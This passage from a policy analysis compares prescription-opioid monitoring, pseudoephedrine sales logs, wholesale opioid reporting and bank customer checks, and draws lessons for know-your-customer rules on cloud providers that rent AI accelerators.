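But Joshi and colleagues say they can't show that the mandates caused the deaths, and another of their results is a reason for caution. In the same model, laws that made naloxone easier to obtain were associated with 16% more opioid deaths. Naloxone reverses overdoses, so these laws seem unlikely to have done so much harm. More plausibly, states passed both kinds of law when deaths were already rising, and the model's adjustments didn't fully remove this effect.

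Research on a different restriction offers some evidence against switching to illegal opioids. Many states have regulated pain clinics, some of which sold opioid prescriptions to almost anyone who paid. *Regulating quasi-legal markets* (2025) found that deaths from prescription opioids fell after these laws, without a measurable rise in deaths from illegal opioids, though its estimates for illegal opioids were imprecise. Closing a clinic also affects people differently from a database search, which any doctor may use to refuse a long-standing patient.

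Experience in the Australian state of Victoria suggests that monitoring needn't do as much damage. The state made checking the monitoring system compulsory in 2020, when Australia also tightened the rules for subsidised opioids. *Prescription opioid supply-restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* (2025) found that opioid-related emergency visits fell among people whose family doctors had prescribed opioids. Visits related to other substances rose briefly, and hospital admissions didn't change. The paper suggests that a focus on patients' health may avoid some of the harms reported in the United States. Because both policies changed in the same year, it is hard to tell which had these effects.

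On this evidence, monitoring probably pushed some dependent people towards illegal drugs, but no one has reliably estimated how many. Mandates spread while heroin and then fentanyl were becoming more common, so researchers have found it very difficult to separate the effects of the two. They also can't yet say whether more people died after switching to illegal drugs than were spared addiction because a doctor didn't prescribe.

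### How patients and doctors have responded

Researchers know less about how monitoring has affected patients' daily lives, partly because insurance claims and death certificates don't record pain or fear. According to *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 article about policies for reducing opioid use, monitoring can improve communication between doctors and patients, but it can also damage the trust between them, leaving patients with undertreated pain and psychological distress. A patient who can no longer get an opioid may have few other painkillers to try.

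Alpert and colleagues cite research based on Kentucky's database in which some doctors who had prescribed opioids only occasionally stopped altogether after the mandate. Their patients would have had to find another prescriber, which could make an innocent patient look more suspicious because the software counts how many prescribers each patient has.

The studies are somewhat reassuring about patients with an obvious need. Buchmueller and Carey found that cancer patients became more likely to receive large quantities after a mandate, perhaps because doctors could rule out misuse. Constantin and colleagues note that earlier research found no evidence that mandates worsened pain control after surgery. People with long-term back or nerve pain are in a weaker position, since often no scan or test can confirm how much pain they feel.

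Mandates may also have harmed Black and Hispanic people more than White people. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which mandates reduced opioid dispensing to Black patients more than to White patients, even though Black Americans had lower rates of misuse and overdose. In their own results, a mandate was associated with 14% more opioid deaths among White people, 23% more among Black people and 32% more among Hispanic people. Deaths from prescription painkillers rose only among Black and Hispanic people.

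Joshi and colleagues suggest several reasons. Doctors were already less likely to prescribe opioids to Black and Hispanic patients in pain, and may have withdrawn them from these patients more readily after a mandate. These patients also have more difficulty getting treatment for addiction, and people are more likely to see them as criminals than as patients. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. Its warning about cause and effect applies here too, especially since fentanyl may have reached different communities at different times.

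Doctors were slow to welcome the databases. Buchmueller and Carey describe complaints about interference in clinical decisions, extra paperwork and the difficulty of interpreting a list of prescriptions without knowing the reasons for them. In the first year of Florida's voluntary programme, fewer than one doctor in ten created a login. Some states protected doctors from prosecution if they didn't check. Mandates required doctors to use the databases, but didn't provide more time or guidance on what to do with a patient who turned out to be dependent.

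### The case against risk scores

One objection to commercial scores such as NarxCare is that they can't observe addiction directly and rely on substitutes such as the number of prescribers. A patient with several illnesses and no regular doctor may have as many prescribers as one who is seeking extra tablets. Buchmueller and Carey acknowledge that poor coordination of care could explain some of the patterns they counted as misuse.

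A substitute of this kind can disadvantage a group even if membership of that group isn't one of its inputs. Disabled Medicare patients are more likely than older ones to show the patterns that suggest misuse. They also have a much higher rate of opioid poisoning, so a high score may reflect a real danger. But a doctor who responds by refusing treatment may be penalising a patient for being seriously ill, when the risk of poisoning could be a reason for closer care.

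Predicting a rare event also tends to produce many false alarms. In Buchmueller and Carey's data, half of the patients who were ever poisoned by opioids had at some point used five or more prescribers within six months, as had 18% of those who were never poisoned. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 patients are eventually poisoned. A warning based on five prescribers would correctly flag 50 of them, but it would also flag 1,782 of the 9,900 who are never poisoned, so about 97% of the warnings would be false alarms. A commercial score uses more information and should do better than this single count, but false alarms will still be common if poisoning is rare.

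Without the full formula, outsiders can't easily establish how much better. Researchers can compare scores with what later happens to patients, but they can't work out exactly which inputs cause the errors. A patient whose record includes another person's prescriptions can't show how much the mistake raised her score. It is also unclear whom she should appeal to, since the company supplied the score, the state supplied the data and the doctor made the decision.

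Vendors and states reply that a score is meant to inform a doctor's judgment, not replace it. This reply has some merit, since the doctor can talk to the patient and prescribe anyway. A summary may also help her notice a dangerous combination of drugs that she would have missed in a long list.

But this defence assumes that doctors have time to check what a score is based on, and states adopt scores because many doctors don't. In Kentucky's emergency departments, the trouble of logging in was enough to change what doctors prescribed. A doctor short of time may well treat a high score as a reason to refuse, particularly if she expects more trouble for prescribing to someone who shouldn't have the drug than for refusing someone who needs it.

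## Three other tracking schemes: cold medicine, wholesale opioids and bank accounts

A prescription database gives doctors information but leaves the prescribing decision to them. Three other American schemes give suppliers a larger role. Pharmacies that sell cold medicine check a shared log that can block a sale. Drug wholesalers must identify suspicious orders from pharmacies, report them and decide whether to ship them. Banks have similar duties for payments and file millions of reports a year.

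### Cold medicine and the shared log

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that amateurs can turn into methamphetamine. In 2004, US police reported more than 24,000 "lab incidents", meaning finds of methamphetamine labs, dump sites, chemicals or glassware. Oklahoma responded that year by requiring buyers to show photo identification and pharmacists to keep the medicine behind the counter and log each sale. More than 30 states had passed laws on retail sales by late 2005. A 2006 federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month.

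Pharmacists can't enforce a monthly limit with paper logs, because each sees only her own shop's sales. Some states therefore adopted electronic logs. The clerk enters the customer's details, and the system adds up what that person has already bought elsewhere and flags the new purchase if it would exceed the limit. The clerk is then supposed to refuse the sale, but can override the system if, for instance, the customer threatens violence. The main system, the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), links every participating state, so a buyer who has reached the limit in Tennessee can't buy more in Alabama.

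The medicine's manufacturers pay for NPLEx. They had a commercial reason to do so, since Oregon had made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in 2006 and other states were considering doing the same. Pink Sheet (2009) reported that the industry was hurrying to show that electronic tracking worked before the push for prescription-only sales became too strong to stop.

The best early assessment is *Drug Control* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report compares tracking with prescription-only laws. In the first seven months of 2012, NPLEx recorded 18.7 million purchases in 17 states and blocked about 500,000, or 2.6% of attempts. The log enforced the limit on each identity, but the number of blocked sales doesn't measure how much medicine the system kept from methamphetamine makers, because some of the blocked customers were probably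 buying for a family with colds.

A fall in blocked sales is just as hard to interpret. Pharmacists denied fewer sales after Western Australia made a real-time log of pseudoephedrine sales compulsory. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* suggests that illicit buyers may have stayed away because they knew the authorities could trace them. They could also have learned to stay under the limit.

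### Splitting purchases among many buyers

The first restrictions worked for a time. Lab incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007, and Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, estimated that state limits on over-the-counter sales cut the number of labs by 36%. By 2010, however, incidents were back above 15,000. The three states that had tracked sales electronically for longest did no better:

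| State | Electronic tracking began | Lab incidents, 2007 | Lab incidents, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |

Officials gave GAO two explanations: a simpler production method that needed less pseudoephedrine, and "smurfing", the drug trade's name for splitting. Organisers recruited people, including students, homeless people and the elderly, to buy the legal maximum at several shops, then pooled what they bought. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100, which left plenty of money to pay the recruits. Because the new production method spread at the same time, incidents might have risen further without the logs.

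A Tennessee case from 2012 shows how easily buyers could evade the log with false IDs. At least eight people used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy 664 grams. That is about 9 grams per ID, or one month's allowance. The system blocked only one of their purchases, and the police discovered the group through a routine traffic stop.

Blocking sales also made some investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used logs that recorded purchases over the limit without preventing them, so police could arrest the buyer or use the offence to get a search warrant. Once NPLEx began refusing these sales, buyers no longer committed that offence, and officers had to find other evidence. Police still found the log useful for watching known suspects and building cases against people they had already caught. A cloud provider would face the same choice between refusing a suspicious customer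 at once and letting the customer continue while investigators gather evidence.

### Prescription-only laws

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required prescriptions. Mississippi's requirement began in July 2010, and by 2011 its lab incidents had fallen 66% from their peak. Oregon's incidents had fallen nearly 63% before its law took effect, and they kept falling afterward. GAO used a statistical model to separate the law's effect from other influences, and found that the law was associated with a drop of more than 90% in Oregon's rate of incidents.

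The law may not deserve so much credit. Incidents also fell by 76% to 94% in the states bordering Oregon, none of which required a prescription, and two 2012 studies with different models produced results that differed from GAO's. In 2011 federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for several months, which removed a reason for local police to report them and may have exaggerated Mississippi's success. Later figures also weaken the case for prescriptions. Between 2012 and 2017 Oregon averaged about seven lab seizures a year, and neighbouring Idaho, which relied on NPLEx, averaged three. Oregon has well over twice as many people, so the rates were about the same.

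Some buyers crossed state lines. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Mississippi IDs. Arkansas and Alabama then tightened their rules for out-of-state buyers.

Cold medicine became less convenient for law-abiding customers to buy. In Mississippi, recorded sales and prescriptions fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, although GAO could not tell how many of the missing purchases were for colds. Even where the medicine stayed available without a prescription, manufacturers reformulated many products with phenylephrine, which they could sell from open shelves. According to CSPI, a consumer group, people already doubted whether phenylephrine worked. ABC News' *FDA says decongestant in many cold medicines doesn't work. So what does?* reports that expert advisers to the US drug regulator concluded that oral phenylephrine, on which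 Americans were spending about $1.8 billion a year, was no better than a placebo.

Both states have since abandoned the prescription rule. Oregon's legislature voted in 2021 to join NPLEx, which would make it the 38th state in the system, according to the manufacturers' trade association (CHPA, 2021). Mississippi followed in 2022. Eddie Hawkins, a sheriff who helped write Mississippi's prescription law, told The Commercial Dispatch that the law was meant to solve the lab problem, not the methamphetamine problem, and that it had succeeded (*Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine*, 2022).

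### When users no longer need the tracked good

Methamphetamine remained easy to buy because most of it no longer came from home labs in the United States. Mexican groups make it in large laboratories with a process based on phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), which requires no pseudoephedrine. Only 26 of the US labs that police seized between 2008 and 2011 were known to use that process. By 2023, that process accounted for more than 98% of the seized methamphetamine that federal chemists analysed, according to DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025). The drug was about 95% pure. In 2023, 36,251 Americans died of overdoses involving stimulants, mostly methamphetamine.

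American pharmacies therefore track an ingredient that the main producers don't use. The records still have some value, since home labs burn people, poison children and cost thousands of dollars to clean up. But the scheme could only affect producers who needed the tracked ingredient and bought it from the tracked shops. Tracking computing power could fail in a similar way if a developer used chips that no participating provider controls, or found a way to train a dangerous model with much less compute.

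Action against large suppliers had a larger but brief effect on the drug market. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two firms that appear to have supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationally. In California the drug's price jumped from $30 to $100 a gram, and hospital cases and arrests fell. The price returned to its earlier level within about four months. The shutdown had such a large effect because the two firms held so much of the ingredient market, but new suppliers soon replaced them.

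### Wholesale opioids

An opioid distributor buys in bulk from manufacturers and delivers to thousands of pharmacies. It must register with the DEA and run a system to identify suspicious orders, which under the regulations include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that differ substantially from the normal pattern. After reporting a suspicious order, the distributor must either refuse to ship it or investigate and conclude that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

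Drug manufacturers and distributors report their transactions to a federal database, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). *Predicting Drug Diversion*, London's critical article on prescription monitoring, describes ARCOS as a record of every sale, delivery and disposal. London notes that the DEA can use such records to track suspicious ordering without looking at any patient's health information.

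ARCOS covered oxycodone and hydrocodone, so the government was receiving the figures as shipments of the two drugs grew. *The Washington Post* counted 76 billion tablets shipped between 2006 and 2012. Annual shipments rose by about half over those years. The public learned how many tablets had been shipped only in 2019, when newspapers won access to data that the DEA had handed over in a lawsuit.

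A distributor could see its own deliveries to a pharmacy but not its rivals', so a pharmacy could hide its total purchases by splitting orders among several distributors. The DEA could see every distributor's deliveries, but it collected the data monthly or quarterly, mostly too late to stop a delivery. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the agency had been slow to respond to the opioid epidemic. The DEA's central file of suspicious orders held reports from only eight companies, because the rest sent theirs to local field offices. The agency also sets the national quota for opioid production, and it allowed oxycodone output to rise roughly fourfold or more between 2002 and 2013.

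### How Masters Pharmaceutical handled suspicious orders

The distributors had their own reasons not to examine orders closely, and one company's records show how a system that should have worked failed. In 2008 the DEA accused Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler, of filling suspicious hydrocodone orders from rogue internet pharmacies. Masters settled for $500,000 in 2009 and promised to build a proper monitoring system.

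The appeals court's ruling in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017) describes the computer program Masters built. For each drug, the program set a limit equal to the customer's highest monthly total over the previous six months. If the customer's orders over any 30 days exceeded that limit, the program held the latest order. It also held orders that came more often than usual or at unusual times.

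An employee then had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it independently and get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the most recent month. The employee also had to read the customer's file, including notes from site visits. Warning signs included queues at odd hours and several cars with out-of-state number plates in the car park. If everything was consistent with a legitimate business, Masters could ship the order. Otherwise it was supposed to refuse the order and report it to the DEA.

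The staff failed to follow these steps hundreds of times. Some deleted the held order, or reduced it until the program released it. Others called the pharmacy and accepted whatever they were told. Sometimes the pharmacy's answers confirmed the suspicion, and Masters still made no report. The DEA alleged that Masters had shipped millions of doses of oxycodone to eight illegitimate pharmacies in Florida and Nevada.

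The legal dispute was over how much doubt makes an order suspicious. The DEA's own administrative judge thought Masters had to report an order only if it concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and she found a single violation. The head of the agency overruled her, reasoning that a suspicion can rest on slight evidence, and revoked the company's registration. Pillard upheld that decision in June 2017, ruling that any order the program had held was suspicious unless someone investigated and removed the doubt.

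Because the limit compared each pharmacy with its own past orders, a corrupt pharmacy that had always ordered huge quantities would have looked normal even if the staff had followed every step. A comparison with similar pharmacies would have been more likely to expose it. Cloud providers that look only for sudden increases in a customer's usage could make the same mistake.

### Who was to blame, and what changed

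Other distributors had similar failures. McKesson, one of the three largest, paid $13 million over its failures in 2008. It then filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, according to the Justice Department. It paid another $150 million in 2017. Penalties of this size, imposed years later, did little to outweigh the revenue a distributor would lose by turning away large customers.

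Lawyers who represent drug companies also blamed the DEA. They complained on FDA Law Blog that it had explained its view of the rule through conference talks, settlements and individual cases, without ever writing clear regulations. The complaint is reasonable for borderline orders, but unclear rules don't excuse deleting them. *DEA Administrative Decisions* (Hull 2018) records a different criticism, that a then-recent act of Congress had severely limited the DEA's power to suspend a company immediately.

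It is also unclear whether the *Masters* ruling improved matters. National Law Review predicted that almost every distributor would have to change how it reported, and doubted that the extra reports would help the DEA. A company that risks its licence by failing to report, but risks nothing by reporting too much, will report anything that might later look suspicious.

The largest penalties came from lawsuits by states, counties and cities. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen finalised a settlement worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also required them to pool their shipment data in an independent clearinghouse, so that a pharmacy could no longer hide the size of its purchases by splitting them among the three. By then most opioid deaths involved illegal fentanyl, which does not pass through wholesale distributors.

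### Bank accounts

Banks have the most developed duties of any intermediary. Before opening an account, a US bank must collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number and verify who the customer is. If the customer is a company, a rule in force since 2018 has required the bank to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company and one person who controls it. The bank must also understand what the account is for, so that it can recognise payments that don't fit that purpose.

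Owners can also avoid the 25% threshold by splitting a company among themselves. Five people who each own 20% all fall below it, although the bank must still identify someone who controls the company. The bank also relies heavily on what the company tells it. Congress tried to create an independent check in 2021 by ordering companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

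Banks make two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. They report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. Splitting a deposit to avoid that report is a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. They also file a suspicious activity report when a transaction of $5,000 or more appears to involve crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. They usually have 30 days to file it, and the money has often been moved by then. They are not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

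In the 2023 financial year, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (about 12,600 a day) from banks and other financial firms, and 20.8 million cash reports. Investigators can't read them all, so they mostly search the database for names and accounts they already have, or use software to look for patterns.

### How useful the reports are

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year, the banks' software produced about 16 million alerts, which led staff to file about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of those reports.

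That figure probably understates how many reports are useful, because an investigator can read a report in the database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office asked investigators directly and gave a more favourable picture in 2020, estimating that 72% of staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most investigators may find the database valuable even if most of the reports in it go unread.

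Banks have good reason to file too many suspicious activity reports, because a regulator may punish a bank for failing to file a report but seldom for filing a useless one. Bankers call this defensive filing. FinCEN tried to discourage some of it in October 2025, when it told banks that a transaction near the $10,000 threshold doesn't by itself require a report, and that they don't need to document each decision not to file.

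Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, put spending on financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion a year in its 2024 survey. The Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that the reporting law's direct costs in 2018 ranged from under 1% to almost 5% of their operating expenses. Smaller banks generally spent a larger share.

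Even with these duties, a large bank can decide that monitoring costs too much. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For more than six years, it had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion, outside automated monitoring while managers held down the compliance budget. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Employees had seen warning signs, as at Masters, but unlike Masters, TD had no automated checks on most of its transactions.

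### Closing the accounts of whole groups

A bank can also reduce its risk by refusing a whole class of customers, a practice known as de-risking. Checking a small money-transfer firm may cost a bank more than it earns from the firm. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of firms that sent money to Somalia, where many families depended on relatives abroad. The bank had handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, and the closures affected senders whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

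The Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that the groups most affected were small money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that pass few transactions through their accounts at American banks. It found that profitability was the main consideration in banks' decisions, and that compliance costs were a factor in profitability. Some customers then turn to cash or informal channels, where investigators can see less. A refused customer may never learn the reason, because the bank can't reveal that it filed a report.

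This is the opposite of the failure at Masters, but it has a similar cause, which is that suppliers keep profitable customers they ought to question and drop unprofitable ones they could safely serve. A rule that only raises the penalty for missing a criminal will make suppliers more likely to question the profitable customers, but it will also lead them to drop more customers they could safely serve.

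### How much crime the banking rules stop

No one knows how much money criminals launder, so every estimate of the share that authorities intercept is rough. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1%, probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1% and calculates that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

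Defenders of the system answer that seizures are the wrong measure. A bank report may help to convict a fraudster after the money has gone, and the checks may deter other criminals from using banks, forcing them into slower and more expensive methods. These are real benefits, but deterrence is very hard to measure, and nobody has produced a reliable estimate of it in more than fifty years of bank reporting. The evidence supports the claim that the records help investigators who already have a suspect, but it gives much less support to the idea that banks regularly discover unknown criminals and stop them.

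### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | Who reports | When | To whom | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription monitoring (PDMP) | Pharmacy | After dispensing, usually within one business day | State database | Prescriber or pharmacist |
| Cold medicine (NPLEx) | Pharmacy or other retailer | Before the sale is complete | Shared electronic log, which police can search | Retailer, when the system says to block the sale |
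| Wholesale opioids | Distributor; manufacturers also report to ARCOS | On discovering a suspicious order; monthly or quarterly for ARCOS | DEA | Distributor; the DEA can also revoke its registration |
| Bank accounts | Bank | Usually within 30 days of detecting suspicious activity; within 15 days for large cash transactions | FinCEN | Bank, which can decline a payment or close the account |

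## Identifying who rents the accelerators

In 2023, American cloud providers did not have to establish who a customer was before opening an account, as banks do, and many asked for little more than an email address and a payment method. Two proposals from that period adapted the banks' procedure to computing power. Researchers wanted detailed checks on the few customers who rent enough to train a leading AI model, while the US Commerce Department wanted providers to check every foreign customer, however small.

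### A threshold that spares ordinary customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains the fullest design. A provider would check a customer only when the customer's total use was likely to exceed a set number of operations. Egan and Heim first suggested the number used to train models such as GPT-4. Their companion paper, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), supported 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order on AI.

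A provider can apply this threshold without looking at a customer's code or data. It already bills by the chip-hour, so it can multiply those hours by the chip's speed to get the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. Heim and Egan calculate that 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, if the chips use 16-bit numbers and reach 40% of their rated speed. At $5 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $350 million.

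Providers usually know about orders of this size in advance. In 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 accelerators generally had to negotiate for them. If a customer's use grew gradually instead, the provider would receive warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would have to either complete its checks before the customer reached 100% or cut off access.

Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it, so the scheme should cost much less than banks' checks on their customers, which cover everyone. The number of customers above the threshold would grow as developers trained larger models. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, which might require a lower threshold, so Egan and Heim want the government to review it regularly.

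The total is only a rough guide to the size of a model. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project may use two to four times as much computing power as that run. A high threshold also misses small models that are dangerous. Some specialised models that needed little computing power have already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and Egan and Heim leave these to other safeguards.

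### Papers and owners

Once a customer is due for checks, the provider would collect its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also collect dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would then check these details against government registers in the United States and abroad. Egan and Heim add that confirming the customer is a real legal entity could help stop an AI system from renting chips for itself.

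The 25% ownership test comes from US financial rules, which also count anyone with substantial control over the company as an owner. Indirect stakes count, so the provider has to trace ownership through chains of companies until it reaches people. If one investor owns three funds and each fund holds 20% of the customer, she has 60% of it, even though none of the funds reaches 25%. The provider will discover this only if it can find out who owns the funds.

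Egan and Heim hoped that identifying customers would become easier once American companies had to report their owners to the Treasury, but the 2025 exemption for companies formed in the United States removed most of that help. A customer will probably still have ownership documents ready for its bank.

Egan and Heim also suggest that government investigators could make their own spot checks. This seems realistic for the few customers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it would be much harder if the threshold were low enough to cover thousands.

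### What would make a provider look again

The customer would have to explain in general terms how it planned to use the computing power, and the provider would look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to. Providers can't easily verify a stated purpose, partly because many promise not to inspect customers' work, but they can compare it with later use. The provider would ask for an explanation if a customer ordered far more computing power than its project seemed to need, or if it had said it would only run a finished model but its machines appeared to be training a new one.

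Some customers would match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and the provider would have to report them. Egan and Heim suggest several red flags:

- The customer appears on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods.
- Its owners, directors or senior managers have strong ties to a country of concern, or large amounts of its data travel to or from one.
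- The source of its money is unclear.
- It wants much more computing power than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

Of these signs, a match with the Entity List is fairly clear evidence if the provider has identified the right company. Ties to a foreign country are much weaker evidence. One suggested factor, a manager's current affiliation with a research institution there, would apply to many scientists with nothing to hide. Egan and Heim want providers to report such customers but don't propose refusing them automatically. A provider might refuse them anyway to avoid the trouble, as some banks do with money-transfer firms.

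### Why watch the cloud as well as the chips

Heim and Egan wrote their companion paper for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. US rules at the time restricted sales of advanced chips to China but didn't stop Chinese companies from using the same chips over the internet, and BIS had asked what to do about this.

Heim and Egan argued that renting out chips is easier to control than selling them. Once a chip has left the country, the United States has no direct way to stop the buyer from reselling it or using it for something else. A cloud provider knows how much each customer uses and can stop the service at any time. They therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would cost American providers business and encourage China to build its own capacity. They wanted providers to refuse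 computing power above the threshold only to organisations on the Entity List. The government could extend the restriction if new models proved dangerous.

This plan depends on officials recognising the danger in time. Heim and Egan expected them to because American developers would probably build the next generation of models first, and Biden's order required those developers to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump has revoked the order, so officials can no longer count on those reports.

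For customers below the threshold, Heim and Egan suggested that providers tell the government every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small orders from China might mean developers were splitting a large project, or sending minor jobs to American clouds to free their own chips for training. The figures could alert officials to the rise but wouldn't identify the customers.

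### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

Egan and Heim suggested combining their scheme with a simpler check on all cloud customers, which the Commerce Department was already preparing. President Trump had ordered that check in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked their targets and quickly moved to new machines. President Biden's 2023 order added requirements that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models and that foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their own customers.

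The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. It covered American companies that rent out computing infrastructure or resell it, but not their foreign subsidiaries. There was no minimum size, and even free trials counted. Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification programme with these steps:

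1. Find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "US persons". The term includes citizens, permanent residents, companies formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. If they all qualify, the checks end there.
2. Otherwise, collect the foreign customer's or owner's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. A company must also name its beneficial owners, using the same 25% test.
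3. Verify these identities before opening the account, using documents or other methods, until the provider has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.
4. Decide what to do if verification fails, such as refusing the account, restricting it or closing it.
5. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

Customers would also have to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it considered them burdensome and unnecessary. Leaving them out made the check less demanding than Egan and Heim's, but probably also easier to pass with a false name.

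A provider would also have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers had its own identification programme, and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If a reseller failed to run its programme and didn't correct the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Every year, providers would certify to Commerce that their programmes met the standard. They would describe their methods, list their foreign resellers and state how many foreign accounts they hadn't been able to verify. The government would not receive most customers' names. Unlike pharmacies, which routinely send prescription records to the state, providers would keep their customers' details until investigators asked for them.

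A provider could avoid most of these duties by persuading Commerce that it had a good programme for preventing abuse. Commerce would consider whether the provider shared information about threats with other companies and cooperated with the police. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

### Training reports and special measures

When a foreign customer arranged to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the type of chip. It would also report how the model's weights were protected and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. Resellers would send the same information to the provider, which would pass it to Commerce.

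The duty covered arrangements that might be easy to overlook. For example, an American company that invested in a foreign start-up partly by giving it cloud credits would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe the start-up would use them to train such a model. Providers couldn't escape the duty by avoiding questions, because the definition of "knowledge" included deliberately ignoring evidence.

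The proposed rule did not set the number of operations that would make a model large enough. Commerce planned to publish technical conditions separately and update them.

Commerce could also impose "special measures" ordering providers to refuse or restrict accounts from a country where many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks, or accounts for a particular foreign person with a record of doing so. A measure could last up to a year unless Commerce renewed it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. That delay would give legitimate customers time to make other arrangements, but it would also give hackers who change servers quickly plenty of time to leave.

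A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $40 million contract, the maximum would be $80 million. Egan and Heim argue that regulators must be willing to impose these penalties, since banks widely ignored their own reporting duties until a large fine in 1985.

### What happened to the proposal

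The Commerce Department appears never to have finalised this rule. Public comments closed in April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in May 2026. A proposed rule doesn't bind anyone, so none of the identification programmes, annual certificates or training reports described above became compulsory under it. Even if the rule had been finalised, Commerce had expected to give providers up to a year to comply.

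Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports and the specific instructions on foreign resellers. It left in place Trump's own 2021 order, which is the basis for identifying foreign customers and imposing special measures. Commerce could therefore revive much of the identification scheme without a new order, but it would need another basis for the training reports.

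### A condition for selling chips to China

Customer identification did become part of a final rule in January 2026, but for a narrower purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to export certain chips from the United States to China and Macau. Officials used to presume they would refuse these applications, but now consider each one individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

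The change covers chips such as Nvidia's H200. It applies only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and H200 have the same rated 8-bit speed, which gives both a TPP of about 15,800. The change also limits how quickly a chip can exchange data with its memory.

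Several conditions concern people who might use the chips without ever possessing them:

- The buyer must have KYC procedures to prevent remote access by military users, organisations on the Entity List and other barred parties. The exporter has to send BIS a description of these procedures.
- The exporter must list the intended cloud customers who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of them.
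- If the buyer rents out the chips, it must not give barred parties access to anything trained on them. It also needs permission before it transfers a trained model's weights to a user whom the exporter didn't disclose.

Other conditions protect American supply. For example, the total capacity of a chip model exported to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers.

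Under this arrangement, the Chinese buyer makes the first check. The exporter collects the buyer's description and certifies it to BIS, which plans to routinely confirm relevant parts by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But the rule sets no minimum for what the buyer must find out about its customers, whereas the 2024 proposal listed the details that every provider had to collect. The exporter prepares its list when it applies for the licence, and a cloud company can gain customers every day after that.

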